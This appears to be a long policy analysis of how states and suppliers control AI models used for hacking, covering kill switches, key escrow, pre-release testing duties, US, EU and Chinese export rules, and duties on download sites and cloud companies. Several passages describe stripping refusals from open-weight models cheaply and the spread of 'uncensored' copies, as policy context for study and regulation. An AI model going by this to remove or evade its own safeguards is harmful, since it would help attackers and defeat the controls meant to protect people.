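A state has good reason to worry about a supplier's controls. A model could stop while a military team is using it to defend a power grid, because a classifier has mistaken the team's analysis of an attacker's program for an attack. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A remote off switch would also give a foreign intelligence service a reason to break into the supplier.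 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticises the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

But taking away the supplier's control doesn't make a model predictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas raised the concern that models would remain unpredictable even without a kill switch. The concern is fair, but it applies to every supplier's models, so whichever company it chose, the Department would have to address it through testing.

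Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments should use open-weight models, because a state that holds the weights does not depend on a company's policies or financial survival. The argument is most persuasive for countries that have no leading AI company and could lose access to American models overnight, as happened with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

Open models lag the frontier by about four to seven months in the tests of hacking ability, although Grogan also claims that they have reached frontier performance. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a Western ministry that chose one would no longer depend on its supplier's policies but would have to worry about how a Chinese company had trained the model. A closed model on a state-controlled server may be the better choice if the contract prevents the supplier from withdrawing it.

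Suppliers have their own reasons for wanting some control. They often know a model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude might fail. A use can also be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it. If a government's own hackers misuse a model on a classified network, people outside the government may have no way to find out. A supplier with no control after delivery has to decide beforehand whether it trusts the present government and any later one that inherits the model.

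### Terms that both sides might accept

The simplest compromise is to supply a fixed version of the model. The contract identifies the model by its hash, the state tests that model, and the supplier cannot change it without the state's consent. Claude Gov already worked much like this. A fixed version removes the fear that an update will change the model during an operation, but not the fear of hidden restrictions, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

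The supplier should therefore disclose the kinds of request it has trained the model to refuse and promise to correct wrongful refusals within an agreed time. Disclosure would not protect the supplier from designation, because the appeals ruling allows designation without deception, but it would let the state discover unacceptable restrictions before it depends on the model. The drawback of supplying a fixed version is that its weaknesses remain.

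Key escrow would protect the state if the supplier went bankrupt or its own government ordered it to stop. A third party, the escrow agent, holds the decryption key and releases it to the state in circumstances listed in the contract. If the supplier does not want to trust one agent with the whole key, the parties can divide it by secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and the supplier, the state and the agent each hold a different point on that line. Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. Real systems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that no one can learn anything about the key from one point alone.

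With this arrangement, the state and the agent could restart the model without the supplier, but the state could not recover the key alone. The agent would have to be based where the supplier's government could not easily give it orders. Even then, export law might forbid the supplier from agreeing to the key's release. A state should settle that question before it signs, since an escrowed key is useless if the agent is not allowed to release it.

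Joint approval means that the state and the supplier must both agree to an action. It can work for planned changes, such as loading a new version, removing a classifier or adding a tool that attacks outside systems. The software in the protected area could refuse such changes unless both had signed them. The model should not need joint approval to keep running unchanged, because the supplier could otherwise switch it off by withholding its signature.

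It is also a poor way to handle urgent decisions. According to the Department's negotiator, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 letting officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two restrictions. Anthropic offered this as a concession, but the Department saw it as a demand for a role in approving military operations. The two sides would do better to agree on exceptions in advance and let a cleared official on the state's side apply them without a phone call.

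When a licence expires, the software could disable the model's tools for attacking other systems but leave the model available for analysing malware and repairing code. The state could then keep using it for defence if a renewal arrived late. Staff could still ask the model for an exploit, so the supplier would also have to keep its classifiers running.

Independent inspectors could check how people had used the model, which attestation cannot do. They could compare signed attestation reports with the site's own logs and tell the supplier only whether the state had kept to the contract. Gomes proposes an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Few states would show foreign inspectors a classified hacking operation, so a domestic inspector whom both the state and the supplier trust is more realistic for now.

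A state can also depend less on any one supplier by using several. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. If the Pentagon can replace one model with another within days, a single company's restrictions threaten its operations much less, and it has less need to demand their removal. But having several suppliers also weakens any company that objects to a use, because the state can turn to a competitor. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns.

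## Testing duties and export controls before publication

A government that wants to limit how much a new open-weight model helps hackers can most easily regulate the company that trained it. Until release, that company holds every copy. It also knows how it trained the model, employs people who can test it, and can be served with an order. Now that Z.ai has released GLM-5.3, rules can require the company to test its next model more carefully, but they can no longer control who has GLM-5.3.

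A duty on developers to test their models has to apply before they release the weights, and it has to define an adequate test. A developer required only to "assess risks" could test the model with its refusals in place and learn little about what it can do once an attacker removes them.

Governments have mostly relied on testing duties and export controls. Testing duties treat the developer as the maker of a risky product. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and publishing a file for anyone in the world to download could count as such a transfer.

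### Voluntary review in the United States

The US scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who will receive it early.

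The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Accounts of the order often call this a 30-day review before release, but 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when the developer first shares the model with those partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or publishing a model, so a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty.

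Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training on it, which matters because open models tend to do much better on public tests than on private ones. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The public knows how it treats open models only from press reports. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people who said that officials announced the exemption at a closed meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost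 ‘open’ models*, describe the exemption in terms that might cover all open models or only the cheaper ones. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether an expensive open-weight model at the frontier would be exempt.

The exemption makes little difference to Z.ai, because the United States could not have forced a Chinese company to join a voluntary programme. It matters more for American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI, which the NSA could easily approach. If the exemption covers them too, the government has given up its review where it would be most useful, because these developers can't correct a model after release.

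Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a reasonable objection to writing a particular test score into law. But the order avoids this problem by telling agencies to maintain the benchmark, and Congress could avoid it too if it made testing a binding duty and let an agency update the test.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has also called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Such reviews could benefit Anthropic by slowing its open competitors, but they would also delay its own releases.

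On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company tests its models as it claims to, but the six companies include no Chinese developer.

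Some states have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on the model by its release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish and follow a safety framework, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is a fifth of California's threshold, so the law did not apply to any Chinese model released by 20 October.

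### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, even as a free download. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as their abilities or number of users.

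Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. For an open-weight model, this protection is useful only until the developer publishes the weights.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can be a close question. A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is

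C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. With 60 billion parameters per token, it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and cross it. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model activates only a small part of its network for each token. Such a model can be very large in total and still stay below the threshold.

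Training compute is also a poor guide to hacking ability. GLM-5.3's large gain in hacking ability over GLM-5.2 came from post-training alone. Post-training compute counts towards the EU threshold, but it could produce a similar gain without taking a model past that threshold. Regulators would then have to notice the new ability and designate the model themselves.

The Act's open-source exemption frees developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also frees developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

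The exemption also requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence probably disqualifies it, while the permissively licensed GLM-5.3-Flash would probably qualify, unless it poses systemic risk.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply and show it in some other way. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four risks, including cyber offence, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of release. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model.

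That last requirement is hard to meet for an open-weight model. A signatory could not reasonably rely on refusals that cost a few thousand dollars to remove. It would have to show that the model's hacking ability remains acceptable without those refusals, or that some other protection survives fine-tuning. The code therefore comes closer than the Act to requiring the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

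The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists the maximum as €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that figure applies to prohibited uses of AI. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

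The main weakness of the EU system for open weights is that developers do not need approval before release. A company can test a model poorly and publish it before the Commission has read the report. A recall would not reach copies on private machines. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would usually not cover a ministry's classified hacking system.

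### Filing and guidance in China

Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 large models that had completed this process by the end of 2025. They argue that this refutes a common American claim that regulating AI in the United States would let an unregulated China take the lead.

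China regulates its AI developers, but it did not design its filing system mainly to measure hacking ability. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of registered models and services. According to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the bureau found that most operators concentrated on preventing models from producing unacceptable content and lacked verifiable control over how people used the output. It described filing as an entry procedure, "not proof of safety". More than 60% of the companies had problems with training data, and over 200 services had not implemented the graded security protection that China requires.

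The filing requirement applies to services, so it covers a developer's own chatbot more clearly than model weights on a foreign website. The regulator can suspend the chatbot. It could also order a Chinese company to remove a download, but neither it nor the EU could recall copies people had already downloaded.

The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, prepared it under the regulator's guidance. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, which may change the balance between attack and defence. The framework contains safety guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate or use AI, along with principles for grading risks and an appendix on agents.

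The framework is guidance and does not make it an offence to publish a dangerous model, but it may influence later binding rules for developers. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. A policy issued in May already requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. In early November an official at China's main economic planning agency said the country intends to build security into AI during development, according to Ding and Anderson.

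### When US export rules apply to a model

US export controls are stronger than the voluntary review. The Commerce Department can forbid a company to send certain technology abroad without a licence, and a deliberate violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. But the rules exclude most published technology, so once a developer posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, Commerce generally cannot control further copying.

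The Biden administration kept that exclusion when it tried to control AI models directly. A January 2025 rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule excluded models whose weights were public, as Gomes points out. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model to some foreign customers, but not to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

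The exclusion had some logic for weights that were already public, since a licence cannot keep a foreign government from obtaining a file it can already download. It makes much less sense before publication. Commerce could write an exception for dangerous weights, as it already does for ready-to-print firearm files posted online. This would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it would do little about models that foreign companies train and publish abroad.

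On 12 June 2026 Commerce used a different power against Anthropic, informing it by letter that it now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as users abroad, but not lawful permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that regulators can impose this kind of requirement on one company confidentially, without first adding the technology to the public control list.

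The order would have kept some of Anthropic's staff away from the models they were working on. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it barred most engineers at the leading laboratories from using their employers' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates its effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

The order ended all access within hours because every request to Fable 5 went through servers that Anthropic controlled or could have disabled. The company did not need to find users or recover anything from them, because they had never held the weights.

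Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day, and users soon downloaded the weights to their own machines. If Commerce had sent Z.ai the same letter, the company could have ignored it. Even if China had ordered Z.ai to shut down its servers, the downloaded copies would have kept running.

Commerce later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, as Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* notes. But some foreign developers used the episode to promote their own models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Z.ai advertised "borderless access" and a Japanese developer promoted its model as free of export-control risk. An order can therefore stop one dangerous service quickly while encouraging its customers to move to models that are harder to control.

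### Is a hosted answer an export?

The legal case against the June order depends on what counts as a "release". US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release, but Fable 5's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code.

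According to the Harvard Law Review, it is a considerable stretch to say that a model is released when a foreign customer uses it remotely. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. On this reading, a foreign customer of Anthropic is like someone who rents time on a computer that stays in the United States.

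The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a valuable part of the model, Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology.

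Programmers write readable source code and turn it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but US rules on releases to foreign nationals still exclude object code. Distillation also takes a lot of work and gives an imperfect copy, so the comparison with object code favours Anthropic's customers.

Another theory avoids the problem by applying export controls to individual answers. According to Harvard Law Review, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This theory fits hacking fairly well, because US rules already cover some technology for developing intrusion software. But it would justify blocking only particular answers, such as a working exploit, whereas the June letter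 covered everything the two models could write, including unrelated text such as recipes.

The letter's legal grounds also fit the order poorly. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals, including those of US allies. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing in part that the models are "informational materials", which some sanctions laws protect.

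If hosted access is not an export, Commerce loses a fast way to stop foreigners from using a closed American model, but it could still control the weights. That matters for sovereign deployments, because delivering a closed model to a foreign ministry's server means sending the weights abroad. A supplier that needs no licence now could later receive a letter like Anthropic's.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An unpublished weights file is one candidate, because few people hold it and the government knows who they are. A hosted service is another, if the courts accept that access can be an export. Chip controls apply earlier, by limiting who can train or run large models. All of these controls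 work better on a closed model than on one that users already have.

### China's draft export ban

China's Commerce Ministry and Science and Technology Ministry proposed their own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and the other 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

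The ban covers AI tools for cyberattacks and for generating and altering malicious code. In an explanation reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies or core government systems. Software that uses AI to find vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain conditions, because defenders need it too.

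It is unclear whether the export ban would cover a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think one important factor may be whether a developer designed a system wholly or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the ban would cover a purpose-built attack agent but not a more capable general-purpose model. If regulators looked only at what a model can do, they might have to ban the export of many of China's best coding models.

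The draft would separately require licences for exporting the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. A model would be covered if it met any one of three criteria: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of ability. ChinaTalk reports that a model could meet the last criterion by ranking in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency. Rankings often disagree, so a developer might not know whether it needs a licence.

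Accounts differ on how these conditions fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter and ranking criteria as applying to models trained on "important data", which roughly means data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the use of important data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, so under its reading a developer could need a licence even if it had used no such data.

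Open-weight developers would get favourable treatment. The ministry says that publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the company would receive almost as soon as it applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt from the controls. Neither arrangement would help with banned technology, since nobody can license an export that the law prohibits. Whether a developer could publish a model would therefore depend on whether the regulator classed it as "banned" or "restricted".

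An automatic licence could still be useful if the developer had to attach the results of a hacking test, but the ministry's explanation does not mention such a condition. The draft also does not cover anything already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies an incentive to release large models before the rules take effect.

The draft also reverses the approach the United States took in June. A Chinese company would not need a technology-export licence to let foreigners use even a restricted model through its website or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests). It would need a licence to give a foreign customer the weights. If it ran the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it could get an automatic licence. This distinction is more workable than the one in the June order because it depends on who ends up holding the technology. Foreign criminals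 could still misuse a hosted model, but the Chinese provider could monitor and ban them.

One part of the scheme took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before making them. This also applies to transfers already under way. The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a report from a state media account that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing within about a week. Through registration, the government learns what is about to leave the country and may get a chance to object, but registration does not require the developer to test anything.

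### GLM-5.3 under each regime

Some of these rules were already in force when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026, and others came too late to apply. The table also shows how China's draft licence rules would apply to a similar model released later.

| Regime | Who must comply | When | Test | Penalty | Effect on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified cyber benchmark | None | Reportedly exempt |
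| California's SB 53 | Developers using over 10^26 operations | By release | Developer's own assessment | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest companies | Below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk offered in the EU | From training onwards | Developer's own evaluation, including adversarial testing | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Bound if over 10^25 operations or designated |
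| China's service filing | Companies offering AI to the Chinese public | Before launch | Security assessment | Fines or suspension | Applies to Z.ai's public service; less clearly to the weights |
| China's interim registration | Exporters of listed technologies | Before export, since 16 October 2026 | None | Depends on trade law | Weights came out too early |
| China's draft licence rules | Exporters of restricted technologies | Before export, once final | Licence review, automatic for open source | Fines or prosecution under existing export rules | Similar model might need a licence |
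| US export controls | Exporters of technology covered by US rules | Before export | Licence review | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Chinese and already public |

The EU had the best chance of imposing a serious testing duty on GLM-5.3. Its enforcement powers began 12 days before Z.ai announced the model and 23 days before it released the weights. If training took more than 10^25 operations, Z.ai should have notified the Commission and tested the model before offering it in the EU. If training took less, the Commission would first have had to designate the model, which would have required evidence of the model's abilities. Much of the outside evidence appeared only after release.

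Collecting a fine could also be difficult. A Chinese company with many paying customers in Europe has reason to obey the Commission, but one that only uploads files to an American website has less to lose in Europe. The EU would have more influence over European companies that build products on the model, though stopping them from using it would not stop an attacker from doing so.

China has much more power over Z.ai because the company's staff and offices are there. Under the draft, GLM-5.3 would not have met the criteria for size and training compute. ChinaTalk reports that no Z.ai model had more than 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model was known to have used 10^26 operations in training. But GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time, so a ranking of specialised abilities might have put it in the world's top ten. Its skill at finding software flaws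 might also have triggered the licence requirement for vulnerability discovery. Z.ai could then have applied for an automatic licence and published the same weights, unless officials decided that the ban on attack tools applied.

The fines are another weak point. China's existing regulations on technology exports set them at one to five times the unlawful income, with criminal prosecution in serious cases. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing directly from the download, so there may be little income on which to base a fine. Prosecution or a ban on future exports would deter it more.

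None of these regimes clearly required an independent test of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, with its refusals removed, before anyone could download the model. Such a test would have been affordable, since Anthropic spent little on removing the refusals. Government testers could also examine a Chinese model before its weights were due out, as the British and American institutes had shown with Kimi K3 in July.

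Allowing enough time for testing is the hard part. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after Z.ai announced the model and 23 days after the weights came out. Even a 30-day hold from the announcement would have ended four days before the assessment appeared. A binding rule would work better if the hold began when the developer gave testers the finished model, and if the developer could not publish the model until the testers had delivered their results.

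## Rules for hosts, computing suppliers, buyers and users after publication

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still regulate the sites that distribute the file, the companies that rent out computers to run it, the businesses that build products on it, and the people who use it to attack others. Suppose a volunteer removes GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the modified copy to Hugging Face. A criminal in Europe downloads it, runs it on a rented server for a month, and then buys a machine to run it at home. The table also includes the case where the criminal pays a company to run the model.

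| Where the model runs or sits | Who can act | What they can see | What applies | Where the user can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | The site | The file, its uploader and the number of downloads | The site's content policy, national law | Another site, or a friend's copy |
| A company selling answers | The seller | Prompts, answers and payment details | The seller's terms, the model's licence | A rented server |
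| Rented server | The cloud company | Payment details and network traffic, but not ordinarily prompts | The cloud company's terms, sanctions, chip rules for some customers | A cloud company in another country |
| Owned hardware | The police, and perhaps the chip seller | Very little before an attack | Computer-misuse law | A smaller model on a cheaper machine |

### Download sites

Hugging Face can delete the file and close the uploader's account, but it is unclear whether its rules forbid stripped models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes Hugging Face's ban on content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. A ready-made attack program plainly breaks that rule. A stripped general-purpose model is harder to classify, because it will write malicious code on request but will also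 do everything else the original does. Hugging Face also requires uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they post a model, but according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, that duty covers child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, not hacking.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had stripped of safeguards with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 "uncensored" models on model-hosting sites by tracing how open models descend from one another, a method that also finds models altered in other ways. Neither figure measures how many of these models could help with a serious attack. Many of the files are probably compressed copies of the same model, or models too small or old to interest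 a skilled hacker.

Deleting the stripped copy of GLM-5.3 would achieve little if the original stayed up, because an experienced team could strip it again for about $1,200. Small models are even cheaper to strip, and the head of an AI security company told WXXI News that a $400 laptop is now enough. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that stripping the largest models is uncertain and can damage them. Removing a well-made copy would therefore at least delay a less skilled criminal. But Anthropic's stripped copy of GLM-5.3 kept nearly all of the original's ability.

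Users also re-upload files elsewhere after a site deletes them. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" and had built a separate website for finding them. The deletions may still have made a real difference to people looking for a model of a particular person, but deleting models used for hacking would make less difference, because attackers need only one good copy of the best model.

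A site could enforce a stricter rule fairly cheaply. It could block exact copies of deleted files by comparing hashes, although changing a single number in the weights would defeat that check. Testing what a model does is harder to evade. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tested apps on Hugging Face and found those that could make nonconsensual sexual images. A site could likewise send a fixed set of malicious hacking requests to each new version of a powerful model and have a person review any version that rarely refuses.

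Governments can make hosting sites act on harmful models. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Hugging Face took steps to comply with Australian law after it warned that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. This was an unusually easy case because that material is illegal almost everywhere. A site would have more trouble deciding which hacking models to delete, since a model that writes exploits also helps penetration testers and malware analysts. For models with strong hacking ability that have been stripped of their safeguards, the site could require an account, a verified identity and a stated purpose before allowing a download. Researchers would keep their access and the police would have a record of who downloaded the model, but the record would not cover copies passed on to others.

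### Companies that sell answers

Instead of downloading an open model, a criminal could pay a company to run one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these hosts. They can apply the same safeguards as any other hosted service. Most customers get the developer's version of the model, with its refusals in place. But some hosts also run weights that customers upload, which could include a copy with the refusals removed.

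No general US law requires these companies to check who their customers are or to filter requests for hacking, and they have little commercial reason to do either voluntarily. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A seller that pays for classifiers and human reviewers would have to charge more than one that does not, and would turn away some honest customers by mistake.

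A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by applying to all of them. It could cover only models that score above a set threshold on hacking tests, and require the seller to verify who is paying, run a classifier by default and keep records long enough to investigate an attack. Customers could have the classifier removed or upload modified weights only if they passed a stricter check, like the one Anthropic runs for security professionals. Without that exception, the duty would recreate the problem that Hugging Face's investigators had with hosted models in July.

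The duty would mostly catch careless or unskilled attackers, because anyone who can set up a server can rent one and install the model themselves. But criminals do use hosted services even when they could avoid them. For example, the group linked to ShinyHunters relied on a stolen key to a hosted service.

### Rented servers

To judge rules for cloud companies, one needs to know how much computing an attacker has to rent. The memory that a model's weights take up is

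memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 has roughly 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, or about 377 at 4 bits, a common form of compression. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 4-bit version and some working memory. Anthropic's figures for stripping GLM-5.3 imply a price of $2 per chip per hour, which would put the server at $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use.

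The cloud company can see where the server's traffic goes, and might notice the server scanning thousands of addresses or receive a complaint from a victim. It would probably not notice a customer who used the server only to search downloaded software for flaws, because that work produces no suspicious traffic.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report the training of models that could help hackers. That rule never took effect. The department's newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also involves customer checks, but BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely in third countries.

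National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. If a data centre will not say who owns its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A foreign data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts serving such a customer above the limit.

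The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also calculates. The eight-chip server that can run GLM-5.3 uses about 1% of the limit. A Chinese company could rent about 95 such servers from one data centre before the rule applied, and the rule does not cover the European criminal.

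The rule can slow the training of the next model. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of the power it could use to train its most advanced models. It also estimates that the rule would extend the American lead by about six months if Commerce enforces it. If Chinese developers then released their open models later, defenders would have more time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. But slower training would also delay models that defenders want.

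ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing in Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge, because the department previously held that cloud computing falls outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. To limit chip smuggling, the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

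The US has meanwhile loosened its policy on chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that exports of Nvidia's H200 to China would be refused with case-by-case review. The importer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A single server with eight H200s, exported under licence, would have over 1,100 gigabytes of memory and could run GLM-5.3 without 4-bit compression.

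Identity checks on everyone who rents a server of this size would reduce misuse more than the 760-chip limit would. Criminals could evade the checks by using stolen identities or a cloud company in a country with no such rule, and small research groups would face some extra paperwork. But investigators would still have a payment record to follow after an attack.

### Owned hardware

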